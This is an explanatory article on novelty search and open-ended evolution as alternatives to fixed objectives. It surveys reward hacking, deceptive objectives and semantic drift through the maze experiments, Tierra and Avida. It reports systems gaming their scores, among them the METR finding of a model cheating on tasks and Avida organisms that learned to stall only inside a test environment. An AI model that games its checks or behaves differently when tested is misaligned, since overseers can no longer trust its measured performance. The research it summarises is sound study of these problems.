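# Open-ended evolution and novelty search as alternatives to fixed objectives: reward hacking and semantic drift

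## Fixed objectives and the search without one

Open-ended evolution is the study of how an artificial system could keep producing new forms indefinitely, as life on Earth has done. It began in artificial life, a field whose researchers build simulated worlds where programs copy themselves, compete and change over generations. Novelty search, a method that grew out of open-ended evolution in 2008, searches for behavior unlike what it has already found, whether or not that behavior brings any goal closer. Both approaches differ from the usual practice in machine learning, where a designer fixes a score in advance and a program searches for ways to raise it.

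The inventors of novelty search objected that, on hard problems, a fixed score can steer the search into a dead end. A program can also raise its score without doing what the designer wanted, a fault that is better known outside the field. These are different problems, so dropping the score to fix one may not fix the other.

### Evolutionary search in outline

Suppose someone wants a simulated creature that can walk. An evolutionary search starts with a *population* of perhaps a few hundred creatures with random bodies and random control programs. The program introduces *variation* by copying creatures with small random changes or combining two parents into a child. During *evaluation*, it runs each creature in a simulator and measures something about it, such as how far forward it moved. During *selection*, it uses the high scorers as parents and discards most of the others. The program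 *repeats* this cycle, often for hundreds of generations. The designer supplies the simulator, the rules of variation and the measurement, but does not design the walking itself.

Researchers call that measurement the fitness function. It is an objective when the designer fixes it in advance to measure progress toward a stated goal. It is almost always also a proxy, a measurable substitute for something harder to measure, as distance covered is for walking. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) gives the example of a program that rates borrowers. The program may be optimized for accurate classification, while the bank and the public want loans that go to the right people and respect legal and moral norms.

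### Reward hacking

When Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in the early 1990s, he tried rewarding forward motion, and his early runs produced tall, rigid bodies that covered the distance by falling over. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score on a proxy without achieving what the proxy was meant to measure. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which a robotic vacuum cleaner earns reward for the dirt it collects. It punctures its own bag, the dirt falls out, and it collects the same dirt again. Repeating this increases its reward without limit but leaves the floor dirty.

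It is hard to say how common reward hacking is in evolutionary work. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers, some about badly chosen fitness functions and others about bugs that evolution found and used, but a collection of anecdotes can't show how often such cases occur. Lehman suspects they are under-reported, because experimenters usually treat a hacked score as their own mistake, fix it, and publish only the version that worked.

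The problem also occurs in recent models. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted detected cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

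Could a designer write a proxy that nothing can hack? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, answer this for reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. (The conference version bears the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.) A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average, with later rewards discounted. Let J₁ be the true reward and J₂ the proxy. The two are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ for which

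J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π′ to π then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, which means that raising it may leave the true reward unchanged but can never lower it.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the second result twice as highly. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is safe, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. This holds at least for a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't.

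This no longer holds if the robot can act at random. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic and does nothing else, then on average it scores ½ on the proxy and is worth ½ to the owner. If it cleans only the kitchen, it scores 0 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. The coin toss therefore scores higher on the proxy even though it is worth less to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them scores all policies the same. The reasoning is simplest when one policy is best on both the true reward and the proxy, and another is worst on both. Suppose a robot tosses a weighted coin at the outset to choose between these two. For any given policy, some weight of the coin gives the same true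 reward on average, and some weight gives the same proxy reward. If these weights differ, a coin weighted halfway between them beats the given policy on one measure and loses to it on the other, which makes the pair hackable. In an unhackable pair, then, the weights must agree for every policy, so the two measures rank all policies alike. A designer who could write such a proxy would already have captured the full ranking it was meant to approximate.

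The result is more favorable for a finite list of policies. If at least two policies on the list really behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. The designer's own proxy may not be unhackable, though, and adding a policy to the list can make a safe proxy hackable. A search that keeps producing novel policies runs this risk repeatedly because it keeps adding to the list.

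The paper fairly acknowledges that its definition is very strict. It counts a pair as hackable even if no training run would ever find the troublesome policy, and a hackable proxy need not lead to actual hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore ties the definition to a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimization leaves the true reward lower than it is under the base policy. In its traffic example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes, and a controller hacks it by doing worse on the true reward than typical human drivers. This is closer to what people mean by hacking in practice. The stricter definition is still the right one for asking what could go wrong before running the search.

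Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must restrict the policies, limit the optimization, or turn to methods that don't optimize a reward function, such as imitation learning. They don't list novelty search among these methods, though at first sight it qualifies.

### Deception

Lehman and Stanley (2008) argue for novelty search in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, pointing out that a simulated two-legged robot is hard to train to walk without first hanging it from a string. The robot falls down at every attempt, so a measure of walking gives the same score whether or not its legs have begun to swing usefully. A search that selects on the score alone will discard the better leg swing, even though it is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable regardless of its own score.

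Researchers call a problem deceptive when following the objective leads away from the solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates this with the woven finger trap, which tightens when one pulls the fingers apart. To escape, one has to push them together first, which looks like a step backwards. The paper loosely defines a problem as deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. David Goldberg's older technical definition, from 1987, concerned small genetic building blocks that fail to combine into the best solution. The looser definition lets Lehman and Stanley blame the objective function, but it also makes deception depend partly on which algorithm one thinks reasonable.

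Experimenters had already tried to remedy misleading objectives by protecting unusual candidates from competition, setting graded series of easier tasks, and splitting one objective into several. Lehman and Stanley argue that these methods don't fix the underlying problem, since a sufficiently misleading objective will mislead any method that relies on it alone. They propose using novelty as a proxy for stepping stones, scoring each candidate by how much its behavior differs from earlier behavior and letting progress toward the goal happen as a by-product. However, *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) reports solving deceptive problems by breaking the objective into many parts and selecting on those, with no explicit reward for diversity. The problem may therefore lie less in having a goal than in reducing it to a single number.

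Reward hacking and deception are easy to confuse because both look like the result of a bad score, but the score behaves differently in each. In reward hacking, the score rises while the goal goes unmet, as with Sims's falling towers, whereas in deception the score itself stalls, as with the robot that keeps falling down.

Fixing the flat graph may not prevent the wrong creature. Suppose the second designer stops selecting on distance and keeps whatever moves in a new way. Legs that swing differently now survive, so the search can get past the deception and may eventually produce a walker. A tall body that topples over also moves in a new way, so the search keeps that too. When the run ends, the designer wants one creature out of the thousands and picks the one that went farthest, which brings back the proxy. If the toppling body is tall enough, it will have gone farthest and the designer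 will pick it.

A milder form of this gap between score and aim appears in real software. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, built a program for two Atari games on which earlier methods had failed. Montezuma's Revenge requires hundreds of precise actions between rewards, and Pitfall adds small penalties that lead ordinary learning programs to stand still. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to one of them, and explores from there. On Montezuma's Revenge it scored over 43,000 points with no built-in knowledge of the game, almost four times the previous best. But the exploring phase may solve only a version of the game without chance events, and a sequence of moves that scores well there can fail once chance returns. A second phase uses the best sequences as demonstrations to train a player that can cope with chance. Mhammedi and Cohan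 (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, steer exploration toward states the program has seldom visited, and they found high-scoring sequences with about a tenth of the play that standard curiosity-driven methods needed. Their search also produces only sequences, which may contain useless loops, and a second phase has to turn them into a player.

Both methods still prefer higher game scores, so neither is a search without an objective. They support the narrower claim that better exploration can lead a search to high scores without producing the skill the designer wants. The Go-Explore case is not reward hacking either, because its designers set out to solve the simulated game by "exploiting any available means" and planned the second phase from the start. If they had stopped after the first phase, the score would have overstated how well the program could play.

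### Semantic drift

Semantic drift here means a gradual change in what a score, descriptor, word or instruction picks out, until it no longer matches what its author meant. The term is borrowed from linguistics, where it means the slow change of a word's meaning, and from language processing, where it describes what happens when a program expands a list of words from a few examples and the list gradually fills with words of another kind. Writers on open-endedness more often discuss control, and misalignment that develops over time.

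Ecoffet and colleagues describe a tension between creativity and control. They distinguish the *ideal objective*, which the experimenter has in mind, from the *explicit incentives* that drive the search. In an ordinary search, the incentives are nearly always a direct translation of the objective, but in an open-ended search they are often closer to a guess about what sort of pressure might eventually produce something good. Biological evolution, for example, selected for survival and reproduction and produced intelligence. Because the link is so indirect, the results can stray further from what the experimenter intended.

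Semantic drift can occur when the score stays the same but the search produces candidates for which it no longer measures what it used to. A vacuum cleaner's dirt sensor may measure cleaning well on a carpet but become useless once the machine has learned to reach the flower bed. Lehman concludes from research on reward design that a fitness function should be trusted only in situations like those that occurred in training, because those are the ones its designer had in mind. An open-ended search, however, is meant to move beyond those situations.

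Sometimes the judge changes instead. The judge is the formula, person or trained model that decides which candidates count as good, new or interesting. A formula stays the same, but a person gets bored or learns to see finer differences, and a laboratory may replace one model with another. The same candidate can then pass one month and fail the next.

The people running a search can also change what they want from it. For example, the owner of a vacuum cleaner might have a baby and start to care more about noise than about dust. The machine's dust sensor is still accurate, and the machine is still good at what its owner used to want.

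These forms of drift can occur together, and keeping old products helps to tell them apart. If today's judge gives an old product a different mark, the judge has changed. If the mark is the same but the owner no longer likes the product, the owner's preferences have changed. If neither has changed and the high scorers of recent generations still look wrong, the search has probably left the region where the score was a good measure. This last kind of drift often ends in reward hacking, though hacking can also appear in the first generation, without any drift.

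Drift is also not always a loss. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth in human life comes from people going beyond what evolution selected them for, and that the designers of an open-ended search might want its products to do the same. Designers who hope for surprises can't object to every departure from their original intention, so they have even more need to know which departures took place. Two questions therefore apply to each case, beginning with a simulated robot in a maze: what did the search exploit, and what happened to the meaning its designers intended?

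## Novelty search in a deceptive maze

In 2008 Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot that had 400 time steps to drive from a starting point to a goal in a two-dimensional maze. Six rangefinders measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions. Four more sensors worked as a compass, each firing when the goal lay within its slice of the view. A small neural network turned these readings into steering and speed commands. The robot never saw the maze from above, so the search had to find a network that could drive rather than a route on a map.

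Lehman and Stanley built deceptive mazes, with dead ends that ran close to the goal. A search that rewards closeness to the goal tends to leave robots stuck in these dead ends, because a robot that backs out moves away from the goal and scores lower. Lehman and Stanley tested whether a search that ignored the goal would do better.

### How the algorithm works

Novelty search keeps the usual evolutionary cycle and changes only what the program measures. The designer first picks a behavior descriptor, the few measured features used to compare candidates. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley chose the robot's final position, a pair of coordinates. Two robots that end at the same point count as identical, even if one drove straight there and the other wandered.

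The program repeats these steps:

1. Run a new robot in the maze and record where it ends.
2. Measure how far that position lies from the final positions of the current population and of the archive, a stored set of earlier robots that were highly novel when they appeared.
3. Compute a novelty score from those distances.
4. Add the robot to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Breed the next robots from those with the highest scores, with small random changes.

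The novelty score, which Lehman and Stanley call sparseness, is the average distance from a candidate to its k nearest neighbors:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

In this formula, x is the candidate, μ₁ is its nearest neighbor, μ₂ is the next nearest, and so on. The formula printed in 2008 starts its sum at 0, so taken literally it adds k + 1 distances and divides by k. *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* (Wiegand, 2020) starts the sum at 1, which matches the description in words.

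Suppose k is 2, the archive holds four final positions: (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (10,10), and scores ignore the current population. A robot that ends at (0.5, 0.5) is about 0.71 away from each of the first three points, so its score is 0.71. A robot that ends at (9,9) is 1.41 from (10,10) and 12.04 from the next nearest point, so its score is the average, 6.73. The second robot is far more likely to become a parent, wherever the goal is. If (9,9) then enters the archive, another robot that ends there has neighbors at distances of 0 and 1.41, so its score is only 0.71.

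The example also shows why k should be larger than 1. With k = 1, the first robot to end at (9,9) would have scored only 1.41 because one earlier robot happened to stop nearby, even though that part of the maze was almost empty. Lehman and Stanley used 15 neighbors and found that moderate changes to this number made little difference.

Lehman and Stanley started the archive threshold at 3.0. The program lowered it by 5% if 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry and raised it by 20% if more than four robots entered in that time. Every robot also had a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its score. It is unclear which distance measure they used. The 2008 paper gives Euclidean distance, while *Abandoning Objectives*, their 2011 paper with the same maze results, gives squared distance. Squaring gives distant neighbors more weight in the average and changes what a threshold of 3.0 means,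 so anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which version Lehman and Stanley ran.

The networks came from NEAT, an existing method that starts with small networks and adds nodes and connections over the generations. Small networks can produce only simple behavior, such as driving into a wall. Once robots have hit all the walls within easy reach, a new robot can score well only by getting past one. Lehman and Stanley expected this pressure to lead the search to more capable robots, until one reached the goal simply because no robot had ended there before.

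### Results in the two mazes

Lehman and Stanley compared three kinds of selection, keeping all other settings the same. The first selected for novelty. The second selected for an objective, scored as 300 minus the robot's final distance from the goal (the 300 only keeps the score positive). The third was a control that gave robots random scores. They ran each kind of selection 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. A robot solved the maze if it finished within five units of the goal.

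| Selection | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search was about three times as fast as selecting for closeness to the goal. On the hard maze, selecting for closeness worked no better than selecting at random, while novelty search succeeded in 39 runs, taking 35,109 evaluations on average. Random selection tried just as many networks and usually failed on the hard maze, so the number of networks tried does not alone explain novelty search's success.

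The number of evaluations novelty search needed on the medium maze varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20,447, which is more than the average. But the difference between 39 solved runs and 3 is much too large to be luck. Novelty search also produced smaller networks, with about 25 connections on the medium maze compared with 67 for objective-based search. Lehman and Stanley suggest that compact solutions often lie behind deceptive stretches that an objective-based search can't cross.

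One could object that straight-line distance is a poor objective because it ignores walls. A designer with a map could have rewarded shortening the remaining distance along the corridors, which would have removed the dead ends from the score. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, accept that a better objective is conceivable. They answer that the maze stands for problems whose intermediate steps nobody knows, where a designer can only reward resemblance to the goal. This is a fair answer, but the experiment then shows only that a reasonable-looking objective can be worse than none, not how often real objectives are that bad. In 2011 Lehman and Stanley warned readers against concluding that novelty search is simply "better". By then Mouret had repeated the maze experiment with a different evolutionary algorithm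 and found that novelty alone reached solutions fastest, while novelty combined with the objective found more exact ones.

### Can novelty be deceived?

Lehman and Stanley explained the result in 2008 by saying that "novelty cannot be deceived", because it ignores the objective. In 2011 they narrowed this to deception "with respect to the objective". The narrower claim is true almost by definition, because a novelty score doesn't estimate progress toward the objective and so can't estimate it wrongly. But the score can still mislead the search in other ways.

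A robot's network may have begun to turn it away from walls, but it still gets stuck in a corner where dozens of robots have ended before. It may be only one mutation away from leaving the corner, but its novelty score is close to zero because the descriptor records only where it stopped, not how it got there. Measuring novelty by final position rewards many stepping stones that a score based on closeness to the goal would miss, but it also misses some.

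The goal also influences the experiment in other ways. Lehman and Stanley chose final position as the descriptor because, in their words, "what is important is reaching a certain location". A designer who didn't know the goal could just as well have picked the robot's average speed. Each robot also has compass sensors that indicate where the goal is, although the search doesn't reward it for going there. Finally, the program must check every candidate against the goal to determine when to stop, as the 2011 paper points out.

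The designer's knowledge of the goal shapes the space that novelty search explores, but this does not make the search objective-based, because novelty determines its direction within that space. The check for success has no effect on which robots reproduce, and a robot at the goal scores no higher than one in any equally unexplored part of the maze.

Lehman and Stanley's wording varies on whether novelty is itself an objective. They describe the hard maze as solved "when finding novel behavior is the objective", but in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* they consider "searching entirely without an explicit objective". Novelty is an objective if the word means any score that a search tries to raise, but not if an objective has to measure progress toward a stated goal, because where a high novelty score lies depends on where earlier robots have been. The second meaning is the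 useful one for explaining the maze results, but novelty search still has the difficulties of proxies under it, since novelty is a proxy for stepping stones.

Wiegand objects to the word "objectiveless" on different grounds. He argues for judging novelty search by its whole archive rather than by individual candidates. A candidate enters the archive only if it is far enough from the points already there, so the archive spreads out to cover the space while its points stay well apart. The ideal result is an ε-net, in which every point in the space lies within a distance ε of some archive point and no two archive points are closer together than ε. An archive can be closer to or further from this ideal, so the search has a goal in that sense even when no candidate does.

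Wiegand tested a simplified novelty search in an unbounded five-dimensional space, with 50 runs of 500 generations for each setting. In every version with a separate population, the search stopped improving its coverage of the space within 500 generations. He concludes that novelty search can converge, contrary to claims that it keeps diverging. His argument about the archive is stronger than this measurement. By his definition, packing depends on the smallest distance between archive points, but he describes estimating it as half the largest distance, which grows whenever the archive spreads out. He also measured distances between genomes, not behaviors, so the speed at which his searches converged is weak evidence about robots in a maze.

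Researchers also disagree about why the archive helps. Lehman and Stanley argued in 2008 that it keeps the search from returning to places it has already visited. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux reply in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (2022) that going back is often desirable and that the archive can even make it possible. On their account, the archive mainly corrects lopsided exploration, which arises when the descriptor is poor or when small changes to a genome have very uneven effects on behavior. A 2011 experiment by Lehman and Stanley fits the view that a complete memory isn't essential. They limited the archive to 250 entries, with each new entry replacing the oldest, and novelty search still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs at about the same speed.

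### Choosing what counts as different

Designers influence novelty search mostly through the descriptor. Woolley and Stanley call it the most challenging part of the method. Kistemaker and Whiteson analyzed it in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* because researchers had good evidence that novelty search overcomes deception but poorly understood what its performance depends on.

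The 2011 experiments on the hard maze suggest that a longer descriptor need not hurt novelty search, even though it allows more ways to be different. When Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position at up to 200 moments instead of only at the end, giving a descriptor of 400 numbers, novelty search did about as well as before. They also made the descriptor cruder by laying a grid over the maze and treating all robots that ended in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grid sizes, and only four of 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. With the worst grid, which had only 16 squares, novelty search needed 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as with the original descriptor.

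In a third test, Lehman and Stanley used the objective itself as the descriptor, so a robot counted as new if its distance from the goal was new. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. The descriptor treated robots on opposite sides of the goal as identical if they were equally far from it, even when one was in a dead end and the other was on the way through. A coarse grid does less harm because it groups robots that end near each other, and these often have similar prospects. Lehman and Stanley conclude that merging behaviors hurts the search when it hides stepping stones, and can help when it removes differences irrelevant to the task.

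The opposite mistake is to record differences that don't matter. In their 2008 paper, Lehman and Stanley imagine a checkers program that plays a world-class opponent and tries to lose in new ways until it runs out of them and finds a way to win. This would work only if the descriptor grouped losses into a manageable number of kinds. If every different sequence of moves counted as a new way to lose, the program would not run out of them in any practical amount of time.

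The same failure is easy to construct in the maze. Suppose the descriptor recorded whether the robot was turning left or right at each of the 400 time steps. A robot could then stay at its starting point and twist from side to side. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, or roughly 10¹²⁰, and two random patterns differ at about half of the steps, so new ways of twisting would keep earning high scores for as long as the program ran. A robot might still reach the goal by accident, as happened in a few runs with random selection, but the novelty score would not help it get there.

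This descriptor has 400 numbers, like the position descriptor that worked, but the two treat a robot twisting on the spot differently. Such a robot's position never changes, so under the position descriptor only the first one counts as new, and any later one has to go somewhere to count as different.

A designer who switches from an objective to novelty replaces one proxy with another, and the new proxy can also be hacked. The twisting robots are an example of this if the designer was using novelty to find stepping stones toward a robot that can drive through a maze. They are not reward hacking if the designer wanted new patterns of turning, since the robots produce those.

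Novelty has an advantage as a proxy over a fixed reward, which would let the vacuum cleaner with the punctured bag repeat its trick forever. Repeating a trick lowers its novelty score because the archive fills up with earlier instances. This protects against a single exploit but not against one with endless variations, like that of the twisting robots, which never need to repeat themselves.

### Open spaces and uniform sampling

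Lehman and Stanley tested something close to this in 2011 by removing two outer walls from the hard maze. A robot could then drive out into a large empty area, where it could end somewhere new by setting off in a slightly different direction. Novelty search solved this maze in 5 of 100 runs, compared with 39 of 40 with the walls in place. Selecting for closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100 runs, which was not significantly different from novelty search.

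Opening a gap in the maze's wall produced the closest thing to measured reward hacking in these experiments, although the paper doesn't use the term. Rewarding robots for ending in new places is useful inside the maze because getting there usually takes some skill at avoiding walls, but outside it takes no such skill. The gap therefore caused semantic drift, because a high score no longer identified robots that had learned something about the maze, even though the formula and the descriptor stayed the same.

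In *Novelty search*, Doncieux and colleagues (2019) offer a theory that helps explain both the success and the failure. They argue that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random search in the space of behaviors, and they checked that their model was consistent with a standard novelty search experiment. A program can't sample that space directly. It can generate random networks, but it can't directly generate one that ends at a given spot, because the relation between a network and its behavior is too complicated. Random networks might mostly do a few simple things, such as running into the nearest wall, while novelty search gradually evens out the distribution of behaviors.

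If the theory is right, the chance of success depends largely on what fraction of the behavior space counts as a solution. Suppose, for illustration, that the goal takes up one-thousandth of the area the robot can reach. Uniform sampling would then hit it about once in every thousand draws. If removing the walls made the reachable area a hundred times larger, hitting the same goal would take about a hundred thousand draws. The search could remain just as good at finding new behavior but become far worse at finding the behavior someone wants. However, the theory covers long-run behavior better than it covers how quickly a search approaches uniform coverage, and that speed may be what matters in a hard problem.

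Novelty search may do more than cover the behavior space uniformly. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020), Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues measure an individual's evolvability by how much of the reachable space its mutated offspring cover, and how evenly. Evolvable individuals should spread early in a run, since their offspring are the first to arrive in empty regions. But the researchers found that novelty search keeps producing evolvable individuals long after it has reached the edges of the space, and they suggest that the constantly changing novelty score is responsible.

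Novelty search therefore favors evolvability, although nobody wrote it into the score. This helps if the descriptor is good, because a population that varies easily is useful for later problems. But the twisting robots would also count as evolvable if their offspring twisted in many different ways.

### A walking robot

The maze is small, and its walls help constrain the search. In 2011, Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a harder task, controlling a simulated two-legged robot with six degrees of freedom. The robot could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. The objective was to travel as far as possible in 15 seconds. For novelty search, the descriptor recorded the position of the robot's center of mass once a second, so that two ways of walking to the same place could count as different.

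Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search traveled 4.04 meters on average, compared with 2.88 meters for objective-based search. The best single robot traveled 13.7 meters with novelty search and 6.8 meters with objective-based search. About 80% of the novelty runs found a repeating, oscillating gait. More than 40% of the objective-based runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps, because they had settled on a way of lunging or falling that gained distance early but did not lead to further improvement.

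These results show that novelty search can work outside mazes, but the descriptor's scale favored robots that walked far. Lehman and Stanley squared each distance from the starting point before recording it, to match the objective, which also used squared distance. Robots at zero and one meter along an axis therefore differ by 1, while robots at four and five meters differ by 25 − 16, or 9. The novelty score squares these differences again, giving 1 and 81, so the same extra meter counts far more for a robot that has already walked a long way. Novelty search still did not reward distance directly, and a robot that fell over in a new way could score well. A comparison with unsquared positions would show how much of novelty search's advantage came from the scaling.

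Physics also restricts the walker. A robot that falls stays where it fell, so it can't keep reaching new positions without learning to balance. Lehman and Stanley doubt that novelty search would work as well for classifying patterns, where neither walls nor gravity limit what a program can do. Even in a suitable task, novelty search doesn't tend to improve a solution once it has found one, so they recommend refining promising results with an objective-based search.

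### Novelty with a minimum requirement

In the enclosed maze, novelty search can continue after a robot has reached the goal. New robots then end at slightly different points, which count as new under the formula, and some may need complicated networks to reach them. Lehman and Stanley admit that a human observer would find the results "underwhelming". They distinguish complexity that serves some function from complexity that serves an *interesting* function, and leave the gap between the two for later research. The novelty score cannot make this distinction because it rewards any measured difference.

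Lehman and Stanley's first remedy restricts which candidates may reproduce, without considering how interesting they are. In minimal criteria novelty search, which they began to investigate in 2010, a candidate has to pass a fixed test before its novelty counts. The idea comes from biology, where every organism must survive long enough to reproduce but can do so in many ways. They therefore suggest viewing natural evolution as a process that finds many ways of doing the same thing. In an engineering task, the test can be any condition that rules out large regions of useless behavior, and candidates get no extra credit for passing by a wide margin.

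For the maze without outer walls, a natural requirement would be that robots end inside the original boundary. Robots that drove off into the empty area would leave no offspring, and the search would again have to find ways around the inner walls. This depends on the designer knowing where the useless region is. The requirement can also be too strict. If robots had to finish close to the goal, the search would discard the same stepping stones that the original objective did, and if no robot in the first population met the requirement, the search would have nothing to select from.

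A pass-or-fail test is still a proxy, and a candidate can pass it in ways the designer didn't foresee. The twisting robots would satisfy the boundary rule because they never leave the starting point. To exclude them, the designer would have to add a rule that the robot must move, and then perhaps another against robots that drive in small circles.

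## Digital organisms with no goal but survival

A designer writes both the descriptor that novelty search depends on and the test that a minimal criterion adds. Artificial-life researchers had already built simulated worlds with neither, in which a program leaves descendants only if it survives long enough to copy itself. Lehman and Stanley offered novelty search as a shortcut to the continual invention that researchers hoped such worlds would produce. Since nobody scores the programs, one might expect no reward hacking in these worlds.

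### Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes Tierra, a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. Ray, a biologist, started each run with a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. He had written it to debug the simulator and had not designed it to evolve. The program finds its own beginning and end, subtracts one from the other to get its length, reserves a block of memory that size, and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then starts running too.

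Tierra gives each program a small slice of processor time in turn. It flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and also flips bits at random across the whole memory at a lower rate. Once the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and a program moves up when it makes an execution error, so the reaper mostly removes old and faulty programs.

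The first parasites arose from the way programs find code in memory. A program can't overwrite its neighbors, but it can run their instructions. When it needs its copying routine, it jumps to the nearest code with a matching pattern of four markers. In Ray's original program, that code is its own routine. One flipped bit in instruction 42 turns the pattern that marks the copying routine into the pattern that marks the end of the program. A program with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring lack the copying routine. They can't reproduce alone, but if a complete program lies within a few hundred instructions, the jump lands in that program's routine, which then copies the parasite.

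A parasite takes less time to copy than its host, so it spreads until hosts become too scarce for most parasites to reach one. Ray found that the two populations rose and fell in cycles. Some programs of 79 instructions then resisted the 45-instruction parasite, but a 51-instruction parasite got past their resistance. Other programs became hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor copied the hyper-parasite. After hyper-parasites had driven the parasites extinct, programs of 61 instructions appeared that could reproduce only beside others like themselves. Cheaters of 27 instructions later occupied the space between these programs and captured their processors.

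Ray argued that free evolution would find "implicit fitness functions that we would never think of", and the parasites are evidence for this. But his settings still influenced which programs did well. Giving every program an equal slice of processor time favors short ones, and the parasites flourished under settings like this. When the settings favored long programs, programs usually grew larger, and in one run they grew past 23,000 instructions.

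The parasites were not reward hacking, because Ray had no proxy for them to raise and they may have increased the diversity he wanted. When he ran 20 sizes of host together without mutation, eight sizes survived. When he added a parasite, 16 survived, including the parasite, though this compares only two runs. There was semantic drift, however, because Ray wrote the jump to find a program's own copying routine, and in a parasite the same instructions find another program's.

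### Avida and the test environment

Avida, a later platform, also starts from a handwritten program that only copies itself, but it rewards organisms for computing. An organism that reads in numbers and outputs the result of a logic function then runs its code faster, so it can reproduce sooner. The experimenter chooses which functions earn this bonus, so Avida combines open competition to reproduce with a reward fixed in advance.

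*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* retells how Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study the evolution of complex features. The hardest function they rewarded, EQU, checks whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. It evolved in about half of the populations, using between 17 and 43 instructions. Several successful lineages had gone through harmful mutations on the way, two of which cut fitness by half. These mutations were stepping stones, since each put the program into a state from which a later mutation could complete EQU.

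The same inventiveness caused trouble for Charles Ofria when he studied how organisms cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to isolate their robustness to harmful mutations, so he had to stop them from also getting faster by performing tasks. He added a filter that paused the system at every mutation, measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment, and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates in the main population stayed level at first, as he expected, but then began to rise.

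Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, while replicating quickly in the main population. This required no planning, because the filter removed fast mutants that replicated quickly in the test and kept any that happened to stall there.

He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. Suppose an organism has one chance to perform a task during the test and one afterward, and performs it with probability p each time. It passes the test if it doesn't perform the task there, and it benefits if it performs the task afterward, so the probability of both is (1 − p) × p. This reaches its maximum of one quarter when p is one half. An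 organism that always performed the task would fail the test, and one that never did would gain nothing from passing.

Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and, during the experiment, eliminating any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

Ofria's filter was a proxy, because he used slow replication in the test to stand for slow replication in the population. The organisms evolved a way to pass the test without having the property he wanted, which is reward hacking with survival as the reward. Once an experimenter decides which organisms may reproduce, passing the check becomes part of surviving, and a population adapts to it as it adapts to parasites or a shortage of memory. Better inputs only changed which adaptation worked. The final fix removed the separate test and measured replication in the population itself, which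 Ofria could observe directly. A designer may not be able to do the same for a property that is rare or slow to appear. The anecdote doesn't include how many populations evolved these tricks, so it shows that a filter can fail in this way but not how often.

### Measuring open-endedness

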